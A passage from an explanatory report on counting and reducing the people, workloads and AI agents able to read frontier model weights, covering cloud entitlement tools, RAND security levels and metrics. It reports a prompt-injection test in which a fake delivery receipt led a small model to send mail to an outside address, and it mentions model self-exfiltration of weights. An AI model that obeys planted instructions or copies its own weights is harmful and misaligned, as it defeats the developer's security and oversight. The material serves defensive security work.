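Exposure time also gives a fairer view of the purge from 60 accounts to 20. Although the count eventually returns to 60, the purge avoids about 368 account-months of exposure in the first year and 800 in total. Raising removals from 5 to 15 percent a month without a purge avoids only about 251 in the first year, because the count falls gradually. After two years, however, the higher removal rate has avoided about 699, compared with 566 for the purge, and the gap keeps growing. A company that fears an attack within months has good reason to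 purge, provided that it also changes the rate of grants or removals.

In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar measure to AI agents, which complete tasks by calling tools such as mail programs and file stores. Their unit, the capability-step, is one capability that the agent could use at a given step of a task but didn't need there. They wrote twelve workflows of four to seven steps, each step requiring one capability, and replayed them under four access policies.

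| Policy | Never needed | Granted too early | Kept after last use | Total capability-steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, from the start | 91.33 | 13.00 | 13.00 | 117.33 |
| Whatever the task needs, from the start | 0 | 13.00 | 13.00 | 26.00 |
| Each capability on demand, then kept | 0 | 0 | 13.00 | 13.00 |
| Each capability for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The figures are averages per workflow.)

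Granting capabilities on demand cut the total by 89 percent compared with full access. The remaining 13.00 consists entirely of capabilities the agent kept after it had finished with them, and that part is just as large under full access. The on-demand policy never revokes capabilities, so the agent ends the task with as many as if it had received the whole set at the start. Hanna's employer likewise gave her each role when she needed it and has not removed the old one.

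These numbers follow from how the researchers built the workflows, so they aren't measurements of real agents. In a three-step task that involves reading a file, changing a setting and sending a message, an agent with all three capabilities throughout has two it doesn't need at each step, for a total of six unneeded capability-steps. If capabilities are granted on demand and kept, the agent has none it doesn't need at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, for a total of three. For n steps, the totals are n(n − 1) and half of that. Equal numbers of four-, five-, six- and seven-step workflows give averages of exactly 26 and 13. The 91.33 depends on how many irrelevant capabilities the researchers put on the list. The policy that scores zero requires knowing exactly what each step needs, and Yu and colleagues present it as a limit that no deployed system would automatically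 reach.

They also ran a small test with a live model, Qwen2 7B, which had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, a fake delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outside address, and the model tried to send it each time. It succeeded in the nine runs where it still had permission to send and failed in the three where that permission had expired after the first message. It completed the original task every time. The test used one small model and one task, and the model behaved identically in every repetition, so it can't predict how often expiry would stop an attack elsewhere. It does show that an attack can exploit leftover access within a single task, less than a minute after its last legitimate use.

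## Cloud entitlement management tools

Companies with tens of thousands of cloud accounts can't compare permissions with logs by hand every month. Many use a cloud infrastructure entitlement management (CIEM) tool, which lists cloud permissions, compares them with use and proposes cuts. These tools automate most of the tedious work, but they define "unused" in different ways and can miss some of the places where a company keeps its model weights.

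### What a tool would do with Hanna's access

An administrator can connect a cloud entitlement management tool to an organization's cloud by giving it a read-only role. The tool then copies the list of accounts, their permissions, the activity logs and a description of each resource. In the three-week assessment that Microsoft's *Entra Permissions Management Risk Assessment Overview* describes for consulting partners, data collectors run for 24 hours before anyone examines the results.

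The tool then works out Hanna's effective access by tracing the two groups to their hundred permissions and removing any that another rule blocks. It checks the logs for use of the rest. Seventy have no recorded use, so the tool gives Hanna a bad score and proposes a policy with only the other thirty. Some tools draft policies from program code instead. According to S&P Global (2026), AWS's Policy Autopilot writes an initial policy from the AWS calls it finds in an application's code.

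An administrator can apply the new policy herself or let the tool do it. The second option requires giving the tool permission to change policies, which will often put the tool and anyone who controls it in tier 0. The company may therefore have more powerful accounts at first, even if the tool later helps reduce the number.

Someone will eventually need a permission that the tool removed. Repokid, an open-source program from Netflix that removes unused services from AWS roles, keeps earlier versions of each policy so an administrator can restore them. Microsoft's former product let people request a permission for a limited period, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*.

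Microsoft's *Phase 2* guide treats permission cuts for software accounts as low-risk because the accounts' activity varies little from day to day. That reasoning works for a job that does the same thing every night, but a backup job may go years without using its permissions to rebuild files after a disk failure.

### Microsoft's Permission Creep Index

Microsoft bought CloudKnox Security in 2021 and released its product in July 2022 as Entra Permissions Management, according to Licensing School's *Microsoft Entra Permissions Management*. The product covered Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, and cost $125 a year per billable resource.

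Its main measure was the Permission Creep Index, a score from 0 to 100 that Microsoft refreshed every hour. Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system* lists two factors in the score, the high-risk permissions that a user holds but doesn't use and the number of resources the user can reach. A score up to 33 was low, 34 to 67 was medium, and 68 or more was high. The guide gives no formula, so customers couldn't use it to recompute a score.

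Microsoft's examples of high-risk permissions were those to modify or delete information. Suppose an engineer, Tom, can delete 500 test machines but never does, while Hanna can read only a single bucket of frontier weights. By these criteria Tom should score high and Hanna low, although Hanna's login would be much more valuable to a thief. The dashboard had a separate list of identities that could access secret information, and Hanna might have appeared there.

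The bands are also a problem, because a user whose score falls from 100 to 68 stays in the high band, while one whose score falls from 68 to 67 leaves it. Microsoft nevertheless told customers that they "only need to track" the index to monitor permission use.

In April 2025, Microsoft stopped selling the product to most new customers. Dadzie (2025), a company vice president, announced in *Important change announcement* that it would be retired on October 1, and Microsoft later moved the date to November 1 to give customers more time to migrate. He wrote that Microsoft wanted to focus on areas where it stood out and leave neighboring ones to partners, and he recommended a product from Delinea. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, suspected that few customers had adopted the tool, because Microsoft withdrew it without a direct replacement. The guess is reasonable, but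 Dadzie gave no sales or usage figures to confirm it.

Microsoft's policy was to delete customers' data within 30 days after their license ended. A company that had tracked its index since 2022 would have lost its baseline unless it had exported the history.

Customers of another Microsoft product, Defender for Cloud, expected to keep the index. *The Future of CIEM in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* (Goldstein, 2025) assured them that the retirement wouldn't affect that product's existing features. On October 20, *11 days remaining* (Dadzie, 2025) repeated that they could keep using the index. Six weeks later, Microsoft announced it was withdrawing the index from Defender for Cloud as well. A company that wants a trend over several years should therefore calculate its main figures from raw permissions and logs that it stores itself.

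### What the cloud providers offer now

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer has separate analyzers for external, internal and unused access. The external analyzer looks for resources open to outsiders. It treats everyone inside the chosen organization as trusted, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, so it would never report Hanna.

The unused access analyzer reports idle roles, passwords and access keys, as well as unused permissions. It can check every service as a whole, but individual actions only where AWS tracks them. At the launch in late 2023, AWS tracked actions for 200 services, according to InfoQ (2023). Since July 2025, AWS (2025) has published the supported actions in machine-readable files, so an analyst can automatically mark all other actions, including reads of S3 files, as unobservable.

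Customers can set the window anywhere from 1 to 365 days, but the analyzer evaluates only permissions that have existed for the whole window, according to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*. If 15 percent of a company's software accounts disappear each month, about 61 percent of new ones last 90 days, but only 14 percent last a year. A company that chooses a 365-day window to avoid mistaken removals would never evaluate the permissions of the other 86 percent or so.

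The number of active findings can also fall while access stays the same. A finding remains active until someone removes the access or archives the finding, and administrators can exclude roles from the analysis by tagging them. Reports should list archived findings and excluded roles next to that number.

The internal access analyzer is more useful for protecting weights. A customer names a resource, such as a storage bucket, and AWS lists the users and roles inside the organization that can reach it. The analyzer checks the policies on the account and the bucket, and any limits set by the parent organization, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*. It has no observation window, because it works from current policies instead of logs. But it counts roles, not people, so 200 engineers who sign in through one role appear as a single entry. It also doesn't work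 for organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

Cost may affect what companies choose to monitor. Sonrai Security's *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* describes the analyzer as free to enable, but AWS charges for unused access findings by the number of users and roles, and for internal access findings by the number of resources. AWS Security Hub includes a free version of the unused access analysis with a fixed 90-day window, according to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*. A company that monitors only its official weights bucket to save money won't learn who can read a copy in a forgotten bucket. AWS also lets customers monitor every supported resource in an account, including ones they create later.

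Google Cloud's recommendations work with whole roles, proposing a smaller one for an account that uses little of its current role.

Microsoft now offers CIEM only as part of Defender for Cloud, which covers Azure, AWS and Google Cloud. It recommends removing inactive accounts and trimming excessive permissions, and it traces paths an attacker could follow from one account to another. In December 2025, Microsoft announced that it would judge inactivity by unused role assignments rather than sign-ins. It also extended the inactivity window from 45 to 90 days, excluded identities less than 90 days old and dropped AWS serverless and compute identities from the check. Counts of inactive accounts from before and after these changes aren't directly comparable.

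Among independent products, Microsoft recommends Delinea's Privilege Control for Cloud Entitlements to its former customers. Microsoft says the product also finds unused and overprivileged identities in the three clouds and gives them a risk score.

| Tool | What it lists | Window | Notable gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, unused access | Idle roles and credentials, unused permissions | 1 to 365 days | S3 file reads, permissions newer than the window, roles that AWS services own |
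| AWS, internal access | Users and roles that can reach a named resource | None | Most resource types, people who share a role |
| Google Cloud, role recommendations | Roles broader than recent use | Up to 90 days | Access lists on single objects, Kubernetes permissions |
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Inactive identities, excessive permissions | 90 days for inactivity | Identities under 90 days old, AWS serverless and compute identities |

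### Proving what a policy allows

To find out whether an outsider can open a bucket, AWS could try sending requests, but it could never try them all. It uses a system called Zelkova instead, which translates policies into logical statements and hands them to solvers, programs that search for a way to make a set of statements true together. In simplified form, the rule for a request r is:

allowed(r) = (some statement allows r) and not (some statement denies r)

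Suppose one statement lets a contractor's account read every file whose name begins with "models/". Another denies access to names beginning with "models/frontier/" unless the request comes from the contractor's office network. The solver looks for any combination of file name and network address that makes allowed(r) true for a frontier file. It finds a request from the office, so the contractor has access. If the company deletes the exception for the office, the solver can prove that no such request exists for any file name or address, including ones nobody has ever used. AWS repeats this process with increasingly specific questions to describe who has what kind of access.

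AWS chose to accept more false alarms from the external analyzer so that it would miss fewer real openings. When Zelkova can't fully determine whether a statement lets an outsider in, the analyzer reports it anyway. The analyzer also accounts for only certain conditions, mainly those an outsider can't directly influence. Some reported openings may therefore not work in practice.

This kind of proof covers only the current policies, so an analyst still has to add the administrators who could grant themselves access. It also can't show whether anyone needs the access, so the analyst has to check logs or ask the team.

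### Generating a tighter policy

Software can also redesign the groups themselves. Kazdagli and colleagues built a program called IAMAX that adds new groups on top of a company's existing ones. For a user u and a datastore d (a bucket or database), the new access is:

new(u, d) = old(u, d) and (some new group contains u and permits d)

A user needs both the old permission and a new group's permission, so a mistake in the new groups can't give anyone additional access. The program chooses groups that remove as many user-datastore pairs as possible while letting everyone keep access to the datastores they have used. If the administrator allows only a small number of groups, the program can't give every user their own group.

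Suppose three engineers share one group with access to four buckets. Two of them use buckets A and B, the third uses C, and nobody uses D. The group grants 12 engineer-bucket pairs, of which five are in use and seven are dormant. If IAMAX may create only one new group, it drops D, which leaves nine pairs, four of them dormant. With two new groups, it can separate the third engineer from the others, which leaves no dormant pairs.

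Administrators would struggle to maintain groups of people with nothing in common, so IAMAX tried to keep dissimilar users in separate groups. Because the companies wouldn't disclose job titles, the researchers trained a neural network to infer from cloud activity which users do similar work. In two of the eight organizations, adding rules to separate dissimilar users immediately made the grouping problem unsolvable.

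The organizations had between 13 and 150 users each. They had 1.4 to 29.9 times as many permission links as they used, so roughly 30 to 97 percent were unused. An industry average can hide such large differences between organizations. IAMAX removed all dormant permissions in most of the organizations with a modest number of groups, though the largest organization needed 50. In later tests, the researchers allowed 20 groups for each of the seven smaller organizations. The smallest had only 13 users, so removing every dormant permission there was easy because each user could have had their own group.

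The researchers also simulated an attacker who takes over one to three randomly chosen users. The new policies reduced the number of datastores the attacker could reach by 86 to 88 percent in the largest organization, but by only 8 to 22 percent in the smallest. The researchers attribute the weak result to users connected to very many datastores. Removing unused access does little to limit users who use nearly all of their access. In a second simulation, the attacker picks the best targets, but the researchers first excluded the 30 percent of users with the most connections, whose accounts such an attacker would want most. Reductions ranged from 41 to 89 percent in three organizations, while two others barely improved.

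IAMAX defines needed access as access that has been used in the past. The tests used recorded data to measure how much access it could remove, and independent security experts checked the resulting policies, but the paper doesn't report how many people would have lost access they needed later.

### Weights outside the covered services

An AI developer's training run might save model weights to a storage bucket, copy them to a shared file system so that hundreds of machines can load them, and leave another copy on a virtual disk. AWS's internal access analyzer would cover only the bucket. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access*, it supports storage buckets and certain databases and database snapshots, but not shared file systems, disk snapshots, container images or encryption keys. If the analyzer lists 12 roles for the bucket and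 300 engineers can log in to machines that mount the file system, the true number of readers is much closer to 300.

The external analyzer covers those other resource types, but it reports only access by outsiders. It can also fail to analyze an encryption key whose policy doesn't let it read the key's settings. AWS then shows an access-denied error, and an analyst should count the key as unknown rather than assume it is safe because it has no normal finding.

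Training clusters often have their own permission systems. Google's recommendations don't cover Kubernetes, and Entra Permissions Management didn't support on-premises or hybrid systems. A company that runs its own machines and directory therefore needs the tier-0 methods as well as a CIEM tool.

AWS's external analyzer can easily miss brief access, even in a service it covers. It can take up to 30 minutes to process a change to a bucket's policy, and up to 24 hours for a change to an organization-wide resource control policy. If an administrator opens a bucket for ten minutes and then closes it, the analyzer may report no finding, although ten minutes could be enough for someone to start copying data. Only a log of policy changes reliably shows that the bucket was opened.

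### Do tools and reviews reduce access?

There are few published before-and-after results from companies that use these tools, and the best-known come from vendors, such as the improvement Microsoft reported in its customers' Permission Creep Index. Microsoft's presentation for consulting partners includes a list of "Key Results" for the final meeting with a customer, prefilled with two figures that match Microsoft's 2021 report. These figures are evidently stock text. A customer who sees such numbers should ask for the query that produced them.

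Sonrai Security argues that most programs stall because nobody dares to remove unused permissions, and that finding them is no longer the hard part. Sonrai sells a removal service, so it benefits if customers believe this, but the bank study supports the point. An organization could test a removal tool by switching it on for a random half of its teams. After six months, it would compare how many permissions were removed, restored and newly granted in each half.

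The older method is the periodic access review, in which managers confirm or remove each of their employees' permissions. The bank study has some of the few measurements of these reviews, which show that they can remove a lot of access, including some that people need. The researchers' three weeks at the bank were too short to measure how much of it was later restored.

A low removal rate is hard to interpret, because there may be few unneeded permissions or the managers may be approving everything without looking. A company can tell which by planting harmless permissions that employees clearly don't need. Suppose it plants 20 and the managers remove five, a detection rate of 25 percent. If they also remove 100 other unneeded permissions, there were probably about 400, and about 300 remain. With only 20 planted permissions, this estimate is rough, since the true detection rate could plausibly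 be from 9 to 49 percent.

The detection rate also affects how long surplus access lasts. A permission that becomes unnecessary at a random time waits six months on average for the next annual review. If managers have a 25 percent chance of catching it at each review, they catch it at the fourth review on average, after 42 months. Quarterly reviews with the same detection rate reduce that to ten and a half months. Managers probably miss the same obscure permissions every time, so some will last much longer. More frequent reviews may also make managers less careful, so a company that moves to quarterly reviews should repeat the planting test to check whether the detection rate has fallen.

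## Listing everyone who can read frontier weights

An access review starts from a list of permissions. A developer may have no such list for its frontier weights, because copies of the files sit in several places and people can reach each copy in several ways. An analyst has to find the copies and then work out who can read each one.

### Finding every copy

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024), lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and sites where another organization runs the model. Each setting probably has its own copy of the weights. Training also leaves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that engineers save at intervals so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. A checkpoint from a few days before the end of training may be nearly as good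 as the finished model, so it belongs in the inventory. Backups also belong there, as do the decrypted copies in the memory of the machines that answer customers' questions.

Some frontier models already took up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more in 2024, so the analyst can look for copies of the weights by searching the company's storage for very big files. But RAND warns that a model can still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. If the original uses 16 bits per weight and takes up 1,000 gigabytes, a 4-bit copy takes up 250 gigabytes, and someone may have split it into fifty files of 5 gigabytes each. A search for files above 500 gigabytes would miss it. Large fragments also matter, because even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

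Researchers make copies that nobody tracks, for example when they move a model to a separate server for an experiment. A company can block such copies or search for them regularly. The search may turn up decoys, since some security teams plant fake weights on a badly protected server and wait for an intruder to open them. Most employees won't know about the decoys, so the analyst should ask the security team before adding an unexpected copy to the list.

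Product names are a poor guide to which copies of the weights exist. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on a document from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has filters that block more kinds of requests, and Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, but anyone who can read the Fable 5 weights also has the Mythos 5 weights.

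An inventory based on released products would also miss models that the company keeps internal, including those whose weights most need protecting. thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has an internal "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which it doesn't plan to release. Anthropic's staff use the model heavily, according to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site.

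### Reading the weights and querying the model

Millions of people send questions to frontier models. A machine with a copy of the weights computes the answers and sends back only those, so sending questions does not give anyone read access to the weights.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where the difference between using a model and reading its weights mattered. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets programs query a model, and used it to query models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it couldn't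 have done if the contractors had left with a copy. The incident was serious, but it wouldn't have changed the number of people who can read weights.

Queries can still reveal some of what is in the weights. The 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* describes two methods: distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the original's answers, and model extraction, which uses the answers to work out the original weights. Researchers have recovered one layer of OpenAI's models through its ordinary API, but Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, knew of no case where anyone had extracted an entire frontier model. Heavy users therefore deserve attention, but they belong on a separate list from people who can read the weights.

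Some research tools are harder to classify. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight. Each request reveals almost nothing, but an engineer who repeats it for every weight gets the whole model. A workable rule is to count anyone who could assemble a usable copy within a year by repeating requests the tool allows. The analyst should record the rule, because a different time limit would change the count.

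### Grants, jobs, administrators and outsiders

For each copy, the analyst starts with direct grants, listing the people whose own accounts, groups or roles give them permission to read the files. Hanna is on this list because of her old tester role.

The analyst also needs the names of everyone who can submit programs that load the weights or change the code those programs run. A researcher may have no permission on the weight files but still be able to submit a program to the training cluster. The cluster runs the program under a workload identity that can read the weights, and the program can save a copy wherever that identity can write. According to RAND, this route was common in 2024 because popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) gave its users full access to the weights.

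Some companies require a second person to approve each change. Neither person can then read the weights alone, so the analyst can record them as a pair instead of adding both to the main list. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that arrangements in which no single person or small group can take the weights could be an important protection. Before relying on an approval rule, the analyst has to check that nobody can skip it, for instance with a "force submit" button.

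Administrators can reach the weights through machines, keys or permissions. To read an encrypted copy, someone must be able to both fetch the file and use its key. Suppose 60 people can fetch an encrypted backup, 25 can use the key, and 18 can do both. The backup then has 18 readers, plus anyone who could grant themselves the access they lack. The analyst can find those people with the same backward search used for tier 0.

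Encryption in storage doesn't keep out the administrators of a machine that is running the model, because the weights are normally decrypted in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to solve this by having the processor decrypt the weights in a protected area that runs only approved code and sends out only the model's answers. The experts RAND interviewed strongly favored it, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on the chips that run AI models, and existing versions didn't protect against physical attacks. Where it works, the machine's administrators can be removed from the list, but the people who can approve new code for the protected area may have to be added.

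Finally, the analyst adds people outside the company. Engineers at a cloud provider, technicians at a data center, and staff at a partner that runs the model on its own hardware may be able to read a machine's memory or disks. The developer should ask each provider how many of its employees could do this, and whose approval they would need. If a provider refuses to answer, the analyst should enter "unknown" and report the total as a minimum.

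### A worked example

A developer's permission lists might contain 130 direct grants on copies of its frontier weights. Many of these grants give the same account access to different copies, and removing the repeats leaves 53 accounts. Five people have two accounts each, so there are 48 people. The analyst records the account names as well as the people, since an attacker could steal each account's login separately. If several people shared an account, she would list all of them.

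She then checks the other routes in turn and adds only people she hasn't already counted.

| Route | People with this route | Already counted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grants | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Research jobs | 67 | 27 | 40 |
| Administering machines, keys or permissions | 31 | 19 | 12 |
| All standing readers | 146 | 46 | 100 |
| Eligible access | 38 | 18 | 20 |
| All weight readers | 184 | 64 | 120 |

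The 12 people added through administration include three engineers at the cloud provider. Most of the 20 who are only eligible are engineers who can activate access during an outage. The company has 100 standing readers and 120 readers in total. Checking only the permissions on the files would have given a count of 48, and adding up the lists without removing duplicates would have given 184.

The last column depends on the order in which the analyst checks the routes. If she had started with research jobs, that row would show 67 and direct grants would show 21, though the total would still be 120. So the column doesn't show how many people would lose access if the company closed a route. If it withdrew all 48 direct grants, 27 of those people could still read the weights through research jobs. The total would fall by at most 21, and by less if some of the 21 also administer machines or have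 eligible access. The analyst should therefore record every route for each person, including those that add nobody to the count.

### Software and AI agents

The example counts only people. The same developer might also have 14 workload identities that can read the weights, including the training system, the servers that answer customers and the nightly backup job. Reporting 120 people and 14 workload identities is clearer than reporting a total of 134, because the total mixes people an adversary could bribe with programs an intruder could take over.

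Each workload identity gets a row showing which copies it can read and where it can write. The row also lists everyone who can direct the identity by giving it instructions, changing its code or using its login. Suppose one of the 14 identities belongs to an AI agent that investigates failed training runs, and 25 researchers can tell the agent what to do. All 25 are already on the list because they can submit research jobs. If a product manager can also send the agent instructions, and it would carry out a request to copy the weights, she becomes the 121st reader, even though she isn't on any permission list for the weights.

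Counting running agents would be much less useful. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its most-used internal platform, but this doesn't show that any of them could read weights. Agents can start and stop within minutes, and thousands can share one workload identity. If 30,000 agents ran under six identities and only one could read weights, the list would need one row for that identity, along with the names of the people who could direct its agents.

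Outsiders may be able to direct an agent without permission by planting instructions in something it reads, as with the fake delivery receipt in the test by Yu and colleagues. Nobody can list everyone who might send an agent a misleading message, so the practical answer is to keep agents that read outside text away from the weights.

An agent might also act without instructions. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, and rates the current risk as low. thezvi is not convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from doing this. An agent with read access therefore stays on the list even if very few people can direct it.

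An agent that can read the weights belongs on the list whether or not anyone monitors it. Logs of what agents do would help the analyst check her list, but they may be incomplete. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's offline monitoring didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computer clusters. At the end of that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

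### How many readers RAND would allow

Nevo told 80,000 Hours that limiting the number of authorized people is "a numbers game", because no organization that wants to recruit or threaten insiders can get to everyone. If an adversary has an independent 0.5 percent chance each year of recruiting or coercing any given reader, its chance of succeeding with at least one of n readers that year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 45 percent for 120 readers, 22 percent for 50 and 10 percent for 20. In practice, some readers are more susceptible than others, and an adversary will target them, so cutting the list from 120 to 50 would reduce the risk much less if nobody could have bribed the 70 people removed.

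RAND recommends limits on access to model weights at five security levels. Each level is meant to defend against a stronger kind of attacker than the one below it, and keeps the protections of the lower levels. The limits describe how many people should have access, not how many people at any developer do.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees, with a log of who opened what |
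| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Relevant employees, including the full development team |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the type of access, and no third-party services |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | No one or two people can physically reach the machines without further approval |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody may work with the system alone |

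At level 2, the security team also tracks who has access to what, possibly with a CIEM tool, and frequently removes permissions that people no longer need. Level 2 doesn't limit how many people can have access, but level 3 does. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work freely with the weights on an isolated network, in a room where they can't bring storage devices in or out. Up to 20 may make copies. RAND doesn't specify whether these groups can overlap, so the maximum total is between 100 and 170 people.

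The developer in the example is further from level 3 than its total of 120 suggests. All 100 of its standing readers can reach a copy that has no restrictions on output, whereas level 3 would let only 50 people work freely with the weights, and only on the isolated network. RAND also wants nobody to have persistent access at this level and suggests renewing permissions periodically, but renewal alone wouldn't turn the 100 standing readers into eligible ones.

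The number of people with access matters even when each person's output is limited. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher has a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need almost 21 years to take out a 250-gigabyte copy, but fifty researchers working together, or a thief with fifty logins, would need five months. RAND suggests capping the number of accounts with such a quota, for example at 50, although its general limit for this type of access is 100 people. With 100 accounts, taking out the copy would take two and a half months.

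The same passage also proposes keeping everyone's combined yearly output below, for example, 1 percent of the size of the weights. For a 1,000-gigabyte model that is 10 gigabytes, less than the 12 that a single researcher could take out in a year under the monthly quota. A developer that wants the stricter protection has to set the combined limit first and divide it among its researchers, rather than copy the quota from the example.

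Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a developer aggressively cuts the number of authorized people, for instance to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to give researchers restricted tools that let them do most of their work without being able to copy the weights. That seems more promising than arguing over a single number, because few of the many people who need to use the model need the weights file itself. But security then depends on the tools, so someone has to test whether users could rebuild the weights from the tools' output.

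*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ext,ends the RAND framework to the techniques that developers use to build their models, keeping the levels for weights and adding separate ones for these techniques. A company can store weights on a few secured servers, but knowledge of how to train a model is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that fewer people know all of it. A developer could cut the number of people who can read its weights to 20 and still have hundreds of employees who know enough to help a competitor build a similar model. Those who can read the weights may also learn some of these techniques, because weights can reveal innovations used to make them.

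### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4, describes ASL-3, a standard meant to make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. Which attackers the standard is meant to stop matters to anyone listing who can read the weights.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, led to a debate about the details of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out its safety commitments. The version under discussion promised strong protection against most attackers, including criminals, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic employees, but not against "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". An insider counted as sophisticated if they had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary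 access.

That is very close to the definition of a weight reader with standing or eligible access. A company could therefore fully meet this version of ASL-3 without claiming to be protected against the people on its own list. The standard mainly covers everyone else, such as an employee in another department who tries to get in. Taking people off the list moves them from the group the standard excludes to the group it covers.

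The debate also concerned the staff of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which provide machines for running Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that it would be a stretch to call everyone at a partner company with persistent access to those machines an insider. If they are insiders, the policy excludes them; otherwise, Anthropic has to be well protected against a corporate espionage team among them, unless another exception applies. The analyst doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a cloud engineer who can read the weights goes on the list either way.

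Anthropic has also published a risk report with an appendix on model weight security, which contains an overview and a list of notable controls. A list of controls helps in judging how hard the weights would be to steal, but with the same controls, one company could have 20 people with read access and another could have 500.

A company may also have counted the people who can read its weights without publishing the number. Anthropic redacted parts of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to make misuse easier or reveal commercial secrets. Technical employees can read the full version, and some external reviewers were due to receive it. There is good reason to keep the names of weight readers and their access routes secret, because they would help an attacker choose targets. The total alone would help much less, so a developer could publish it with the date and a definition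 of who was counted, and let an outside auditor check the names.

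## Metrics that show whether the group of weight readers is shrinking

Three months after listing its 120 weight readers, the developer in the example announces that it has cut direct access to its frontier weights by 58 percent. The figure is correct, but the number of people who can obtain a copy of the weights has not changed.

### One quarter at the developer

At the start of the quarter, 48 people had direct grants on the weight files. Their managers reviewed the list and withdrew the grants of 28 people, leaving 20. Eighteen of the 28 can still read the weights, because they can submit research jobs that load them or administer the machines that hold them. The other ten had no other way to read the weights, so the company made them eligible to activate access when they need it. Nobody else joined or left the list.

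| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with direct grants | 48 | 20 | −58% |
| Standing readers | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Readers with eligible access only | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| All readers | 120 | 120 | 0% |
| Exposure time per quarter, in person-hours | 216,120 | 194,580 | −10% |

The exposure times assume that each person with only eligible access activates it for six hours in a 90-day quarter, which has 2,160 hours. The total for a full quarter is 100 × 2,160 + 20 × 6 hours under the old arrangement and 90 × 2,160 + 30 × 6 hours under the new one. If the company made the change halfway through the quarter, exposure time in that quarter fell by only about 5 percent, and the rest of the reduction will appear in the next quarter.

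The managers' review dealt with the route that was easiest to see and didn't change the research jobs, which give 67 people standing access. If the company changed its cluster so that these jobs could no longer save the weights or send them out, only people with direct grants or administrative routes would keep standing access. That is at most 20 + 31 = 51 people, a fall of at least 43 percent from 90. The whole group would also shrink, as long as the company didn't make everyone else eligible.

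### Eight measures and how to game them

Organizations need several measures to tell whether the group of weight readers is shrinking, because a good result on one can hide a lack of progress on another.

| Measure | Formula | Data source | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing readers | Number of people with at least one working standing route to a readable copy | Permission lists, rights to submit jobs, map of administrators, answers from cloud providers | Close one route and leave another open |
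| All readers | Number of people with standing or eligible access, each counted once | The same, plus eligible assignments | Replace eligible roles with an informal promise of access on request |
| Exposure time | Sum of the hours each person held access | Grant dates, activation logs | Make many people eligible for short periods, each long enough to copy the weights |
| Readable copies | Number of places that hold weights someone can read | Register of copies, storage searches | Count a folder of fifty checkpoints as one copy, or stop searching |
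| Readers added and removed | Readers at end = readers at start + added − removed | Dated lists, log of access changes | Remove people before the count and restore them afterwards |
| Time to removal | Date the last route closed − date the person's role changed | Staff records, log of access changes | Leave out people who still have access |
| Readers with no recorded use | All readers − readers with a logged read in the past 90 days | Read logs, records of who submitted each job | Open a file once a month |
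| People needed for a copy | Size of the smallest group that can obtain a copy together | Approval rules, tests of those rules | Adopt a two-person rule that somebody can bypass |

These measures count only people, so the developer also needs similar figures for its 14 workload identities. It could reduce the number of human readers by giving their tasks to an AI agent that reads the weights.

Reports of exposure time should include the total number of readers, because exposure time gives eligible access very little weight. If each eligible person has six hours of access a quarter, 360 of them add as much exposure time as one standing reader. After moving its ten people from standing to eligible access, the developer could make another 3,590 employees eligible before exposure time returned to its starting level.

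The number of readable copies can rise for a good reason, such as a search that finds copies nobody knew about. The register should record the dates each copy was made and found, so that a manager can tell whether a rise comes from better searching or from people making new copies. Deleting a copy may not reduce the number of readers, because the same people can often read another copy, but it leaves the company with one fewer place where it can get the permissions wrong.

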